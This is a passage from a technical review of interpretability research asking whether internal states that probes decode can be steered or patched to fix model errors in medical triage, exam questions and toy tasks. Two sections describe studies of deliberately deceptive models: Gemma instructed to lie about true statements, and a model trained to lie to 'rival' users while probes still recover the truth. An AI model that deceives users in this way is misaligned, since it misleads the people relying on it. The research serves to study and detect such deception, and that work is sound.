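In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a model's internal states can make it give a correct answer that those states already contain. The task was clinical triage, which means deciding which patients need urgent attention. They used 400 short patient messages, of which three physicians had judged 144 to describe a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. A probe on the internal states of Qwen2.5 7B separated hazardous from benign messages with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's replies flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). The researchers then tried four ways of changing the internal states of this model or a second one, and none of the targeted changes corrected more than a quarter of the missed hazards.

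### The 53-point gap

Basu and colleagues subtract the sensitivity of 45.1% from the AUROC of 98.2% and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions. This subtraction isn't meaningful. Sensitivity is the share of hazards flagged at one threshold, and a model can reach 100% by flagging every message. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen benign message, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

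The other reported figures allow a fairer comparison, and the gap between the probe and the model's replies is large in both sensitivity and AUROC. The probe classified 96.25% of the messages correctly, so it made 15 errors. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, its sensitivity would be 129/144, or 90%, compared with 45.1% for the replies. The AUROC of a yes-or-no output is the average of its sensitivity and specificity (the share of benign messages left unflagged), so the replies have an AUROC of (0.451 + 0.844) / 2 = 0.65.

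However, a high AUROC is easier to reach on these messages because one physician wrote half of them for the study, while the other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

| Source | Hazards | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Written vignettes | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |

Consider a classifier that knows only the source and rates every written vignette as more dangerous than every real message. It can't separate two messages from the same source, so those pairs count half:

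$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{132}{144}\cdot\frac{188}{256} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{132}{144}\cdot\frac{68}{256} + \frac{12}{144}\cdot\frac{188}{256}\right) \approx 0.67 + 0.15 \approx 0.83$$

This classifier uses no medical knowledge and still outperforms the model's replies. The obvious check is the probe's AUROC within each source, but Basu and colleagues don't report it.

The overall AUROC of 0.982 sets a rough lower limit on the probe's AUROC within each source. It leaves fewer than 700 of the 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of hazard and non-hazard cases in the wrong order. If all 700 were among the 132 × 68 = 8,976 pairs of written vignettes, the probe's AUROC on the vignettes would still be about 0.92. The model's replies to the same vignettes had a sensitivity of 47.0% and a specificity of 67.6%, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.57, so the source can't explain the whole gap between the probe and the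 replies. For the real messages, the same calculation gives a lower limit of only about 0.69, and even a direct measurement would be uncertain with 12 hazards.

A more serious concern is that the probe may rely mostly on which words the message contains. Its AUROC was already 0.96 at the earliest layer and never fell below 0.95. The probe's input was the average of the vectors at all positions in the prompt, which at the earliest layer is not much more than a record of the words in the message. A message that mentions swelling lips and a bee sting is easy to classify from its words. In a different setting, *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that probes for harmful prompts had an AUROC of about 0.9 near the start of a model's training, probably because a few tokens were enough to identify those prompts. A classifier trained on word counts alone would show how much of the 0.982 requires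 a language model.

Because the probe averages over the prompt, it also doesn't show where the information was. It can succeed even if no information about the hazard reached the last token, and that would be a failure to locate the evidence.

The 45% is also too low. A program scored each reply by searching for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". But the prompt stated that a care coordinator had shared the message, so a natural reply would be to advise contacting the patient's healthcare provider, which the program counted as a miss. With a refined list of phrases, sensitivity rose to 72.9%, or 105 hazards, so about half of the 79 supposed misses were scoring errors. The model still missed 39 hazards, and the like-for-like gap in sensitivity shrinks from at least 45 points to at least 17.

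*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found smaller gaps in frontier models' cancer treatment decisions, using a different measure. In 3.1–9.1% of cases, depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. This measure needs no probe, but a model can mention the correct step as one of several options without concluding that it is correct.

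### Four ways of changing the internal states

The first intervention used Steerling-8B, a model built so that its computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts, each with an activation between 0 and 1. For each message, Basu and colleagues chose the 20 concepts most associated with the message's type of hazard and overwrote their activations with various values.

For Qwen, which has no such concepts, they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that rewrites an internal state $h$ as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

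$$f = \text{ReLU}(h W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = f W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training penalises both the difference between $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat{h}$ and the total strength of the features, so most features should be zero for any one token. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognisable, such as an allergic reaction, so that they can turn that feature up or down. Basu and colleagues' SAE had 16,384 features at layer 14, and 3,695 of them differed reliably between hazardous and benign messages. The team set the top 20 to their average level in the hazards that the model had detected, or to twice that level.

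The last two interventions were nearly the same. Both took the average internal state for detected hazards, subtracted the average for missed ones, and added the resulting direction to the last token's state, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. Basu and colleagues call the first activation patching, but it is steering in the sense used here, because it adds a fixed direction.

| Intervention | Misses corrected | Detections lost | Random control: corrected | Random control: lost |
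|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 20 concepts to zero (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raise 20 SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Add direction at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | – | – |
| Add direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | – | – |
| Add direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Add direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | – | – |

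The results of changing concepts look like noise. Steerling flagged 36% of the written hazards before any intervention. If it had answered each one again with a 36% chance of flagging it, regardless of the message, it would have corrected about 30 misses and lost about 30 detections. Changing random concepts corrected 26 misses and lost 29 detections. Steerling's replies were apparently sampled with some randomness, and Basu and colleagues report no repeat run without an intervention, so changing the concepts may have had almost no effect. The interventions overwrote values that were already close to zero, averaging about 0.05 for the selected concepts.

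The SAE result is also suspicious, because nothing changed, even with random features. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the edit, and they may have. But an SAE reconstructs a state imperfectly, so passing a layer through one usually changes at least a few replies. The lack of any change could also mean that the edit never took effect. A positive control, using the same code to change a behaviour already known to be steerable, would have distinguished these explanations.

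Only the added directions show signs of a real effect. At strength 5, adding the layer 23 direction gained a net 10 detections, while adding a random direction lost a net 6. The best result, at strength 10, corrected 19 misses and lost 4 detections, which would raise the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80. It has no random control because the researchers ran out of computing time. Since about half of the original misses were artefacts of the scoring, some of the corrections may be changes of wording, such as from "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor". Basu and colleagues also don't report what steering did to the 256 benign messages, so the model may just have become more likely to flag any message.

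### What a failed intervention shows

Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge that current methods can't turn into action. But their steering experiments pushed along the direction that separates detected hazards from missed ones, rather than the direction that separates hazards from benign messages. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.50. Steering also changed only the last token, while the probe read the whole prompt.

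Even a push along the probe's own direction could fail for reasons unrelated to whether the model uses the information. The push might be too weak, or so strong that it disrupts the rest of the computation. Later layers might read the same information from another direction or retrieve it again from earlier positions. A reply of up to 300 tokens also depends on many steps after the first, any of which could undo the change. A failed attempt therefore shows only that adding this direction at this place and strength did not correct the errors, not that the model doesn't use the information or that it had knowledge it failed to express.

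Pairs of messages would make a better test. A physician could edit each message whose hazard the model missed, changing one detail to make it harmless, such as removing the patient's penicillin allergy. If the reply stayed the same, a researcher could look for the point in the network where the two versions stop differing. If the difference never reached the last token, the model had failed to locate the evidence. If it did, copying in the state from a message whose hazard the model flags would help show what was missing.

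### Steering on medical exam questions

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, searched more widely than the triage study for a direction that corrects medical errors, and included some of the controls that study lacked. Liu sampled ten written-out answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of about 10,000 exam questions. Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if it was longer than 200 tokens and at least six of the ten answers to the same question were right. Over 99% of wrong answers are that long, so in practice the label covers wrong answers to questions the model usually gets right. These errors are plausible use failures, since the model can evidently recall the relevant facts most of the time.

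A probe on the last token of the finished answer distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing "other". Its balanced accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. The abstract mislabels the 71.6% figure as balanced accuracy. A different probe, which distinguished overthinking errors from correct answers, reached 81.5%.

Liu then tried 29 configurations of steering, most of them on 1,273 new questions. The configurations used differences between average states, the weights of probes, several layers at once, combinations of up to five directions, and directions taken from the end of the prompt instead of the end of the answer. None reliably raised accuracy. The main version changed it by −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4. Steering every question towards correct answers along a direction common to all types of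 error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. In the conditions that Liu examined closely, steering changed 38–56% of the answers, so it wasn't too weak to have an effect.

Each test had only about a 20% chance of detecting a small gain. Liu argues that 29 results near zero are decisive together, and puts the probability of getting them below $10^{-15}$ if the real gain were 2.5 points. Such a low probability seems to require treating the configurations as independent, but they share a model, a set of questions and in many cases nearly the same direction. The results are good evidence against a large gain, but a gain of a point or two remains possible.

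Liu's explanation is entanglement, meaning that the direction which marks an error also carries something the model needs. To measure this, Liu compared the direction $v$ for one type of error with the average direction $\bar{v}$ over three types:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\lVert v - \text{proj}_{\bar{v}}\, v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

The numerator is the part of $v$ that does not lie along $\bar{v}$. For overthinking the score was 0.119, so 88% of the direction was common to all three. Erasing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. On a subset of 300 questions, erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while erasing each of ten random directions changed accuracy by +0.3 points on average. The model therefore seems to depend on something along this direction. Liu accepts that the direction may overlap with useful computation, or may itself be a necessary part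 of correct reasoning. The specificity score can't distinguish these possibilities, because it measures overlap with the directions for other errors and not with anything the model is known to compute with.

The refusal control checks that the steering code works. Liu used the same code to push the model towards refusing 50 borderline requests, and refusals rose from 4 to as many as 9. In seven cases, pushing towards refusal produced more refusals than pushing towards compliance, and the reverse never happened (p = 0.008, one-sided). This rules out broken code, which Basu and colleagues cannot do for their SAE experiment. However, steering refusals is much easier than correcting medical answers, because a model can settle on a refusal with its first word, whereas a medical answer takes hundreds of words.

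Liu also suggests that specificity might predict whether steering works, because the refusal direction scored 0.999. But this score compares refusal with the average direction for medical errors, and almost any unrelated direction would also score close to 1, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. There is no reason to expect a random direction to steer anything useful, yet it would score about as high as refusal.

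Another result suggests that an intervention can use the information. Liu trained a small non-linear network to adjust the state at layer 16, using the same labelled examples as the linear methods. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.7%, as the network corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct ones wrong (p = 0.025). The gain is modest, and the unsteered model's score varied between 64.0% and 67.4% from run to run. If the gain replicates, the earlier interventions failed partly because they added a fixed vector.

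The probe was more useful for deciding when not to answer. Liu trained a probe to predict whether a finished answer was correct, and on the test questions its AUROC was 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best of five uncertainty scores. Keeping only the 60% of answers that the probe rated highest raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. Filtering answers this way doesn't require the model to use the information the probe detects, so it avoids the problem that makes steering fail. But the probe's signal is weak. Asking the model to state its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.635, though that prompt made the answers worse, and measuring how often ten samples agreed gave 0.804. A majority vote over ten samples was correct on 72.7% of the questions without leaving any out.

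### When the answer format causes the failure

Basu and colleagues' scoring program suggests that some triage failures depend on how a model has to express its answer. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) studied this directly. They gave three open models 60 clinical cases in two versions with the same clinical text. One version ended by asking for a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to emergency). In the other, the model replied freely, and two other language models judged which option its reply matched.

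The table gives the results for cases written in a patient's own style. The last two columns show how well a probe distinguished emergencies from other cases in the multiple-choice version, first using the case description and then using the token just before the answer.

| Model | Accuracy, multiple choice | Accuracy, free text | AUROC, case description | AUROC, before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
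| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.0% | 68.3% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

Multiple choice hurt the smallest model and helped the other two, although the difference for Qwen could be chance. In the 14 cases that the 4B model got right only in free text, its multiple-choice answer was always B (see a doctor within weeks) when the right answer was C (within 24 to 48 hours). Reassigning the letters to different options raised its multiple-choice accuracy to 69.8%, so most of its apparent failure came from the original lettering rather than from misjudging the patients.

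Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the format mainly affects how a model turns its representation of the case into an answer, which would be a use failure in the terms used here. The probe results support this less than they seem to, because the case description comes before the instruction about letters. Attention cannot reach later text, so the model's states over the description must be the same in both versions. They acknowledge this and add checks on which features respond to the clinical text, but the matching scores there provide little evidence about the format.

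The fall in probe accuracy just before the answer is also hard to interpret. For Qwen, the probe did no better than guessing at that point, but the model still chose an acceptable letter in 75% of cases, so the information must have reached the answer. It may have arrived in the last few layers, or the probe may have missed it, since the probe was trained on only 60 cases and used SAE features that reconstruct Qwen's states with an error of about 34%. Steering along the format direction, or removing the associated features, changed at most 2 of 60 answers in the 4B model. Rearranging the letters, which requires no access to the model's internals, changed far more.

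### Features that a probe reads and features that a model uses

Steering may fail because a probe gives weight to the wrong parts of a state. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this with SAE features. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true, and used a probe that separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked the SAE's 16,384 features by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's, and again by how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the gap between the logits for "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

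Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing features on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random ones. The 27% came from removing 54 shared features, and smaller groups had smaller effects. When they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The next table compares groups of 16 features.

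| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest predicted effect on the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The method in the top row, which had the largest effect, uses both the probe's direction and how active each feature is on these statements. A feature can align perfectly with a probe but rarely be active, so removing it usually does nothing. The result therefore doesn't show that the probe's direction is irrelevant to the model. Removing the whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, which is good evidence that the model's answers depend on it.

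That direction's role is less clear. Among 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. If the features carried the model's judgment of each statement, removing them should make its answers less related to the truth, with changes in both directions. The one-sided shift looks more like a lower tendency to answer "True". Tiwari and colleagues describe the effect as control over the output rather than restored honesty, which seems right.

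### A truth bit with little effect under steering

The last case is a game in which the experimenter knows both the truth and what the model should say. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), the prompt states a secret value of 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the other one. It answers with a letter whose meaning changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

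In conversations with allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could learn either one. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals the two are opposites, so a probe that has learned the prescribed answer will rank the true values backwards. This happened in a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with reinforcement learning to lie to every rival. At the final layer, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth, while the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on the same states. The low score alone could be misread as evidence that the model had stopped representing the truth.

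Steering along this second probe's direction had no detectable effect at low strengths. At strengths up to 8.6% of the typical length of the residual stream vector, the trained model gave rivals a truthful answer in 0 of 1,000 trials, the same as without steering. Because the rate started at zero, this test could only have detected an increase. A version of Gemma that had only been instructed to lie told rivals the truth about 20% of the time, and its rate stayed between 21.4% and 22.6% as the steering strength rose eightfold.

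Larger pushes had more effect on the instructed model. At layer 32, the same direction moved the share of truthful answers between 36.5% and 52.4% on trials where the secret value was 1. The ally-trained probe's direction moved it between 16.1% and 92.9%, although that probe was much worse at detecting the truth. At layer 24, with a push about as long as the vector itself, either direction controlled the answer completely. Truthful answers rose to 100% for one secret value and fell to 0% for the other, so the push forced a particular answer rather than making the model more honest.

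Jayabahu also removed the direction, and the answers hardly changed. But a new probe still recovered the value perfectly from what remained, so, as with the incomplete erasures in amnesic probing, this result doesn't show that the model ignores the information. Even with eight directions removed, the value could still be read better than chance.

In this game, the trained model must have used the secret value, because it answered every rival falsely whether the value was 0 or 1. Yet steering produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000, even with a push 1.35 times as long as the typical vector. The probe may have read a leftover copy of the value while the model used another, or the push may have been the wrong kind of change.

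## Errors that cannot be assigned to one stage

Most of the interventions described so far were imprecise, but even perfect repairs can leave some errors impossible to assign to one stage. Some errors are corrected only when both stages are repaired, and others are corrected by repairing either stage alone.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and a researcher can repair either stage perfectly. Repairing only the locating stage corrects 40 errors, and repairing only the use stage corrects 30. Ten errors are corrected by either repair, so they are counted in both figures. Repairing both stages corrects all 100.

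| What corrects the error | Errors |
|---|---|
| Only the locating repair | 30 |
| Only the use repair | 20 |
| Either repair | 10 |
| Only both repairs together | 40 |

If the researcher repairs the locating stage first, 40 errors disappear, and repairing the use stage then removes the other 60. In the opposite order, repairing the use stage removes 30 errors and repairing the locating stage removes 70. The researcher would therefore attribute either 40% or 70% of the errors to the locating stage, depending only on the order of the repairs.

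The Shapley value, which Morais and colleagues estimated for windows of sound, removes this dependence by averaging the number of additional errors a repair corrects over all possible orders. The locating stage gets (40 + 70) / 2 = 55 and the use stage gets (60 + 30) / 2 = 45. This is the same as giving each repair the errors that only it can correct, plus half of the errors in the last two rows of the table. Splitting those errors equally is a convention rather than a finding about the model. The Shapley values also don't predict the effect of repairing one stage alone, which corrects 40 errors for the locating stage and 30 for the use stage.

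The Shapley split also does not show how many errors need both repairs. If 40 errors needed only the locating repair, 30 needed only the use repair and 30 needed both, none of the totals above would change. The four counts in the table are more informative than any two-way split, but getting them requires trying both repairs on every error.

In the contract example, an error needs both repairs if the model missed clause 14 and would have answered 30 days even after finding it. Either repair is enough if the model's habit of answering 30 only slightly outweighs a weak trace of "60 days", since strengthening the trace or weakening the habit would change the answer. Supplying oracle evidence in effect repairs the locating stage first, so this test counts every error that needs both repairs as a failure of the use stage.

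### Interaction between causes

Statisticians meet the same problem when they divide a treatment's effect into direct and indirect effects. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing if aspirin stays at its untreated level of zero. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the indirect effect is also zero, yet the treated patient recovers. Pearl shows that the two effects add up to the total in linear models but not in general.

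The missing amount is the interaction. If $N$ is the number of errors corrected by a set of repairs, then for the 100 errors

$$N_{\text{both}} - N_{\text{locating}} - N_{\text{use}} + N_{\text{neither}} = 100 - 40 - 30 + 0 = 30$$

The interaction is the 40 errors that need both repairs minus the 10 that either repair would correct. Epidemiologists often report interaction separately. *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* describes a method that divides an effect into parts due to mediation, interaction, both or neither. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that the part due to both can be clinically informative and is not just a statistical nuisance.

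The same interaction term appears in activation patching. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that copying a clean state into a corrupted run measures a component's effect while the rest of the network is corrupted. Copying a corrupted state into a clean run measures that effect plus the interaction. They tested this in GPT-2 small on a standard task. A typical prompt introduces Mary and John, has John hand over a drink, and stops just before naming the recipient, who should be Mary. Attention heads called name movers copy her name to the output. Restoring one name mover in the corrupted run raised the correct name's lead by 2.58 logits, but corrupting it in the clean run lowered the lead by only 0.29. The two directions' rankings of all heads had a correlation of 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

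Groups of heads also interact. The known circuit for this task contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Replacing their outputs with corrupted ones lowered the right name's lead by 4.75 logits, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model when the circuit was working but hurt it when the circuit was not, so no fixed share of the model's performance can be attributed to them.

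To measure the interaction between two components, a researcher needs four runs: one with neither changed, one with each changed alone, and one with both changed. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculate that for five components joined by linear connections, a general cubic response has 56 free coefficients, and patching one component at a time determines only 16 combinations of them.

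One experiment tested all four conditions on name movers and the earlier heads that influence them. Changing an earlier head typically altered a name mover's effect by 2.62% of its usual size, although the largest deviation in a typical run was 17.4%. Interaction can therefore be small. But the experiment held the name mover's output constant, so it excluded the main way the earlier heads are thought to act, which is by changing where the name mover attends.

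The interaction was much larger in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026). Gemma 2 2B had to complete three-token patterns in which the last token repeats the first. Without worked examples, it succeeded 1% of the time. Adding a vector taken from runs with ten examples raised this to 86%, but only to 13% when Wessel also disabled the heads that retrieve the answer token. The vector therefore raised accuracy by 85 points with those heads working and by at most 13 without them.

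### Repairs that make a system worse

Assigning an error to one stage is still difficult when the components have clear boundaries. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied an image captioning system with three separately trained components. A detector lists words for the image, a language model writes candidate captions from the list without seeing the image, and a reranker chooses one. Paid workers corrected each component's output, and the system continued from the corrected version. Other workers then judged the captions for 1,000 images.

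| Components corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The gains from correcting each component separately add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting them all together. The totals could be this close even if some bad captions had several faulty components. Captions that need several repairs make the joint gain larger than the sum, captions that any one of several repairs would fix make it smaller, and these effects can cancel out. In one case, the detector gave a low score to a blender that wasn't in the picture, the language model built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker chose that sentence. Nushi and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the three contributions to this error.

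Correcting a component can also make the final caption worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. After the word list was corrected, the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. Correcting the detected activities across all images lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. The difference is seven images and could be noise, but the more accurate input evidently did not help.

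A network's later layers could adapt to a weak locating stage. If a researcher supplied perfect evidence and the answer was still wrong, they would record a use failure, even though the later layers might work well with the input they normally receive.

### Components that compensate

A researcher usually can't correct a network's internal states by hand, as Nushi and colleagues' workers did with word lists. Removing a component is easier, but other components may change in response. While a 7-billion-parameter model recalled facts, McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In their main example, replacing layer 18's output made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the leading answer. They call this the Hydra effect. Because of it, how strongly a layer's own output favoured the answer poorly predicted how much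 removing that layer mattered.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this compensation for single heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes removing a helpful head even improved the prediction. Perhaps 30% of the effect came from the rescaling step before the output, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what is left.

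*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that apparent repair is often not a response to damage. In four models that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues weakened these neurons' signal in steps and measured 81 later components. In 52 of them, opposition to the verdict was already present and weakened roughly in proportion to the signal. Another 16 moved with the signal. These proportions may not hold for the whole network, because the researchers selected components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false".

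Testing components in combination can reveal backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures each component's effect before and after removing the main components, and looks for effects that grow. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a backup head whose effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 logits after they removed the name movers. But three other heads that earlier researchers had labelled as backups had about the same effect either way, so components still need to be tested even if they have already been labelled.

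### Dormant pathways

Patching only one direction of an internal state can create an effect that the network never produces by itself, even though it seems more precise than replacing the whole state. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden neurons. The first copies the input but does not affect the output. The second can affect the output but is always zero. The third copies the input and determines the output.

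To see how the illusion works, suppose the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. An input of 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. The runs differ by 4 in the first neuron and 0 in the second, so patching the first run from the second along the direction that weights these two neurons equally adds the average, 2, to each. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

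The patch used variation in a disconnected neuron to activate a dormant one, so it only appears to show where the network stores the input. Copying both neurons completely gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

The same thing can happen in a real model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that, on the name task, patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the right name's lead by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer gave −8% on the same measure. Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole state is a useful but not decisive check, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than the whole state. Checking the size of the edit doesn't help much, since a patch along one direction is never larger than the full difference between the two states.

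Another group argued in a published reply that such effects can still be meaningful. One point in their favour is that a pathway that is dormant on the test prompts may be active on others. But if the pathway was dormant when the model made a particular error, a repair that works through it doesn't show which stage failed.

### Prompts, measures and unnatural states

The choice of corrupted prompt affects which heads patching identifies, as well as the size of the peaks that Zhang and Nanda compared. On the name task, when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, patching in the two directions ranked GPT-2 small's heads similarly, with a correlation of 0.92. When the corrupted prompt repeated no name, the correlation fell to 0.51. This second kind of prompt also revealed heads that help to detect repetition. Swapping the names preserves the repetition, so these heads should behave much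 the same on both the original and the swapped prompt.

The choice of metric can also make the two repairs appear to interact. Suppose the right answer's logit is 3 below a wrong answer's, and each repair raises it by 2. The right answer is still 1 logit behind after one repair, and 1 ahead after both. Accuracy improves only after both repairs, even though their effects on the logit difference are additive. If the right answer had started only 1 logit behind, either repair alone would have fixed the error. Some of the errors in the last two rows of the first table could therefore come from a network in which the effects of the two stages are additive.

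Patching can also put the network in a state that no input would produce. Ahmad and colleagues place every ablation on a scale where +1 is a neuron's normal value for a statement, −1 is its value for the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint. Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 for a true statement and 4 for a false one. Setting it to zero puts it at −5 on this scale for the true statement, far beyond its value for a false one, and at +5 for the false statement, which exaggerates the original signal. Setting it to 5 instead would remove the distinction and keep the neuron within its usual range.

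### Correcting a run and corrupting it

Copying states from a right run into a wrong one can also give very different results from copying them the other way. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, sampled 20 completions from Qwen2.5 1.5B for each of 61 prompts. On 27 prompts, at least two completions were right and at least two were wrong. For eight of these prompts, Akarlar then copied the internal state from one kind of run into the other just after the first generated token.

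Copying activations from a run with a wrong answer into a run with a right one made the answer wrong in up to 87.5% of trials, at layer 20. Copying in the other direction corrected the answer in at most 33.3% of trials, at layer 24. Averaged over all 28 layers, the corruption rate was 68.5% and the correction rate was 16.0%. Akarlar compares wrong answers to a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave. Patching four successive tokens instead of one at layer 20 raised the correction rate from 12.5% to 33.3%.

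The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than it looks from the percentages, partly because all the controls concern corrections. Akarlar compares the corruption rate with the 10.4% of fresh answers that were right, but the relevant baseline is how often a correct run would turn wrong without a patch, or with a patch from another correct run. Since the model rarely answered these prompts correctly, any disruption might usually have produced a wrong answer.

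The correction rate is also uncertain, because each condition had only 24 trials. For a single token at layer 20, the paper reports rates of 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3% in different experiments. If the true rate were 12.5% at every layer, the rate for patches from unrelated prompts, the highest rate among 28 independent layers would still reach 33.3% about 17% of the time.

A more basic problem is that the right and wrong runs were identical until the model sampled its first token. Asked to complete "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", the model answered correctly (Naypyidaw) in three of 20 samples and wrongly in the other 17, often with Yangon. The model drew both answers at random from the same probabilities, so comparing the runs can't show whether the locating stage or the use stage was at fault. A researcher would instead have to explain why the model gave Yangon such a high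 probability, perhaps by comparing this prompt with one that reliably produces the right answer.

### More than one valid explanation

The division of errors between locating and using evidence also depends on which components a researcher assigns to each stage, and more than one assignment may fit the evidence. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) listed every candidate explanation for small networks trained on toy tasks. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations that met the usual criteria. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) extends the question to pretrained language models, testing every subset of a group of neurons to see whether separate parts can each do the same job. If they can, two researchers could assign components to the stages differently, pass the same tests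 and report different shares of errors for each stage.

### What a patching-based split should report

The problems above suggest several controls:

- **All combinations of repairs.** Researchers should test each error with neither stage repaired, each repaired alone and both repaired, then report the four counts. Rerunning the unrepaired model shows how many errors disappear by chance.
- **Both directions of copying.** Each direction needs its own baseline. For corrections, this is a patch from another wrong run, and for corruptions, a patch from another right run.
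- **An input without the evidence.** If the same patch still produces the right answer, it may be supplying the missing information, as late patches can.
- **Random changes of the same size.** *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) keeps the size and position of each ablation but removes its relation to what the component computed. Wessel's random vectors, matched in length to the real one, left accuracy at 0.5%, so the gain to 86% did not come from disturbance alone.
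- **The whole state as well as the chosen direction.** Researchers should also patch only the part of the direction that later layers can read, and check whether that part varies on normal inputs.
- **More than one corrupted prompt and measure.** The individual logits belong alongside accuracy, together with a check that the patched states resemble those from real inputs.
- **Tests with likely backups removed.** Conditional co-ablation is one way to do this.
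- **Separate data for choosing and testing.** Researchers should pick the best layer, head or direction on errors that they leave out of the final result.
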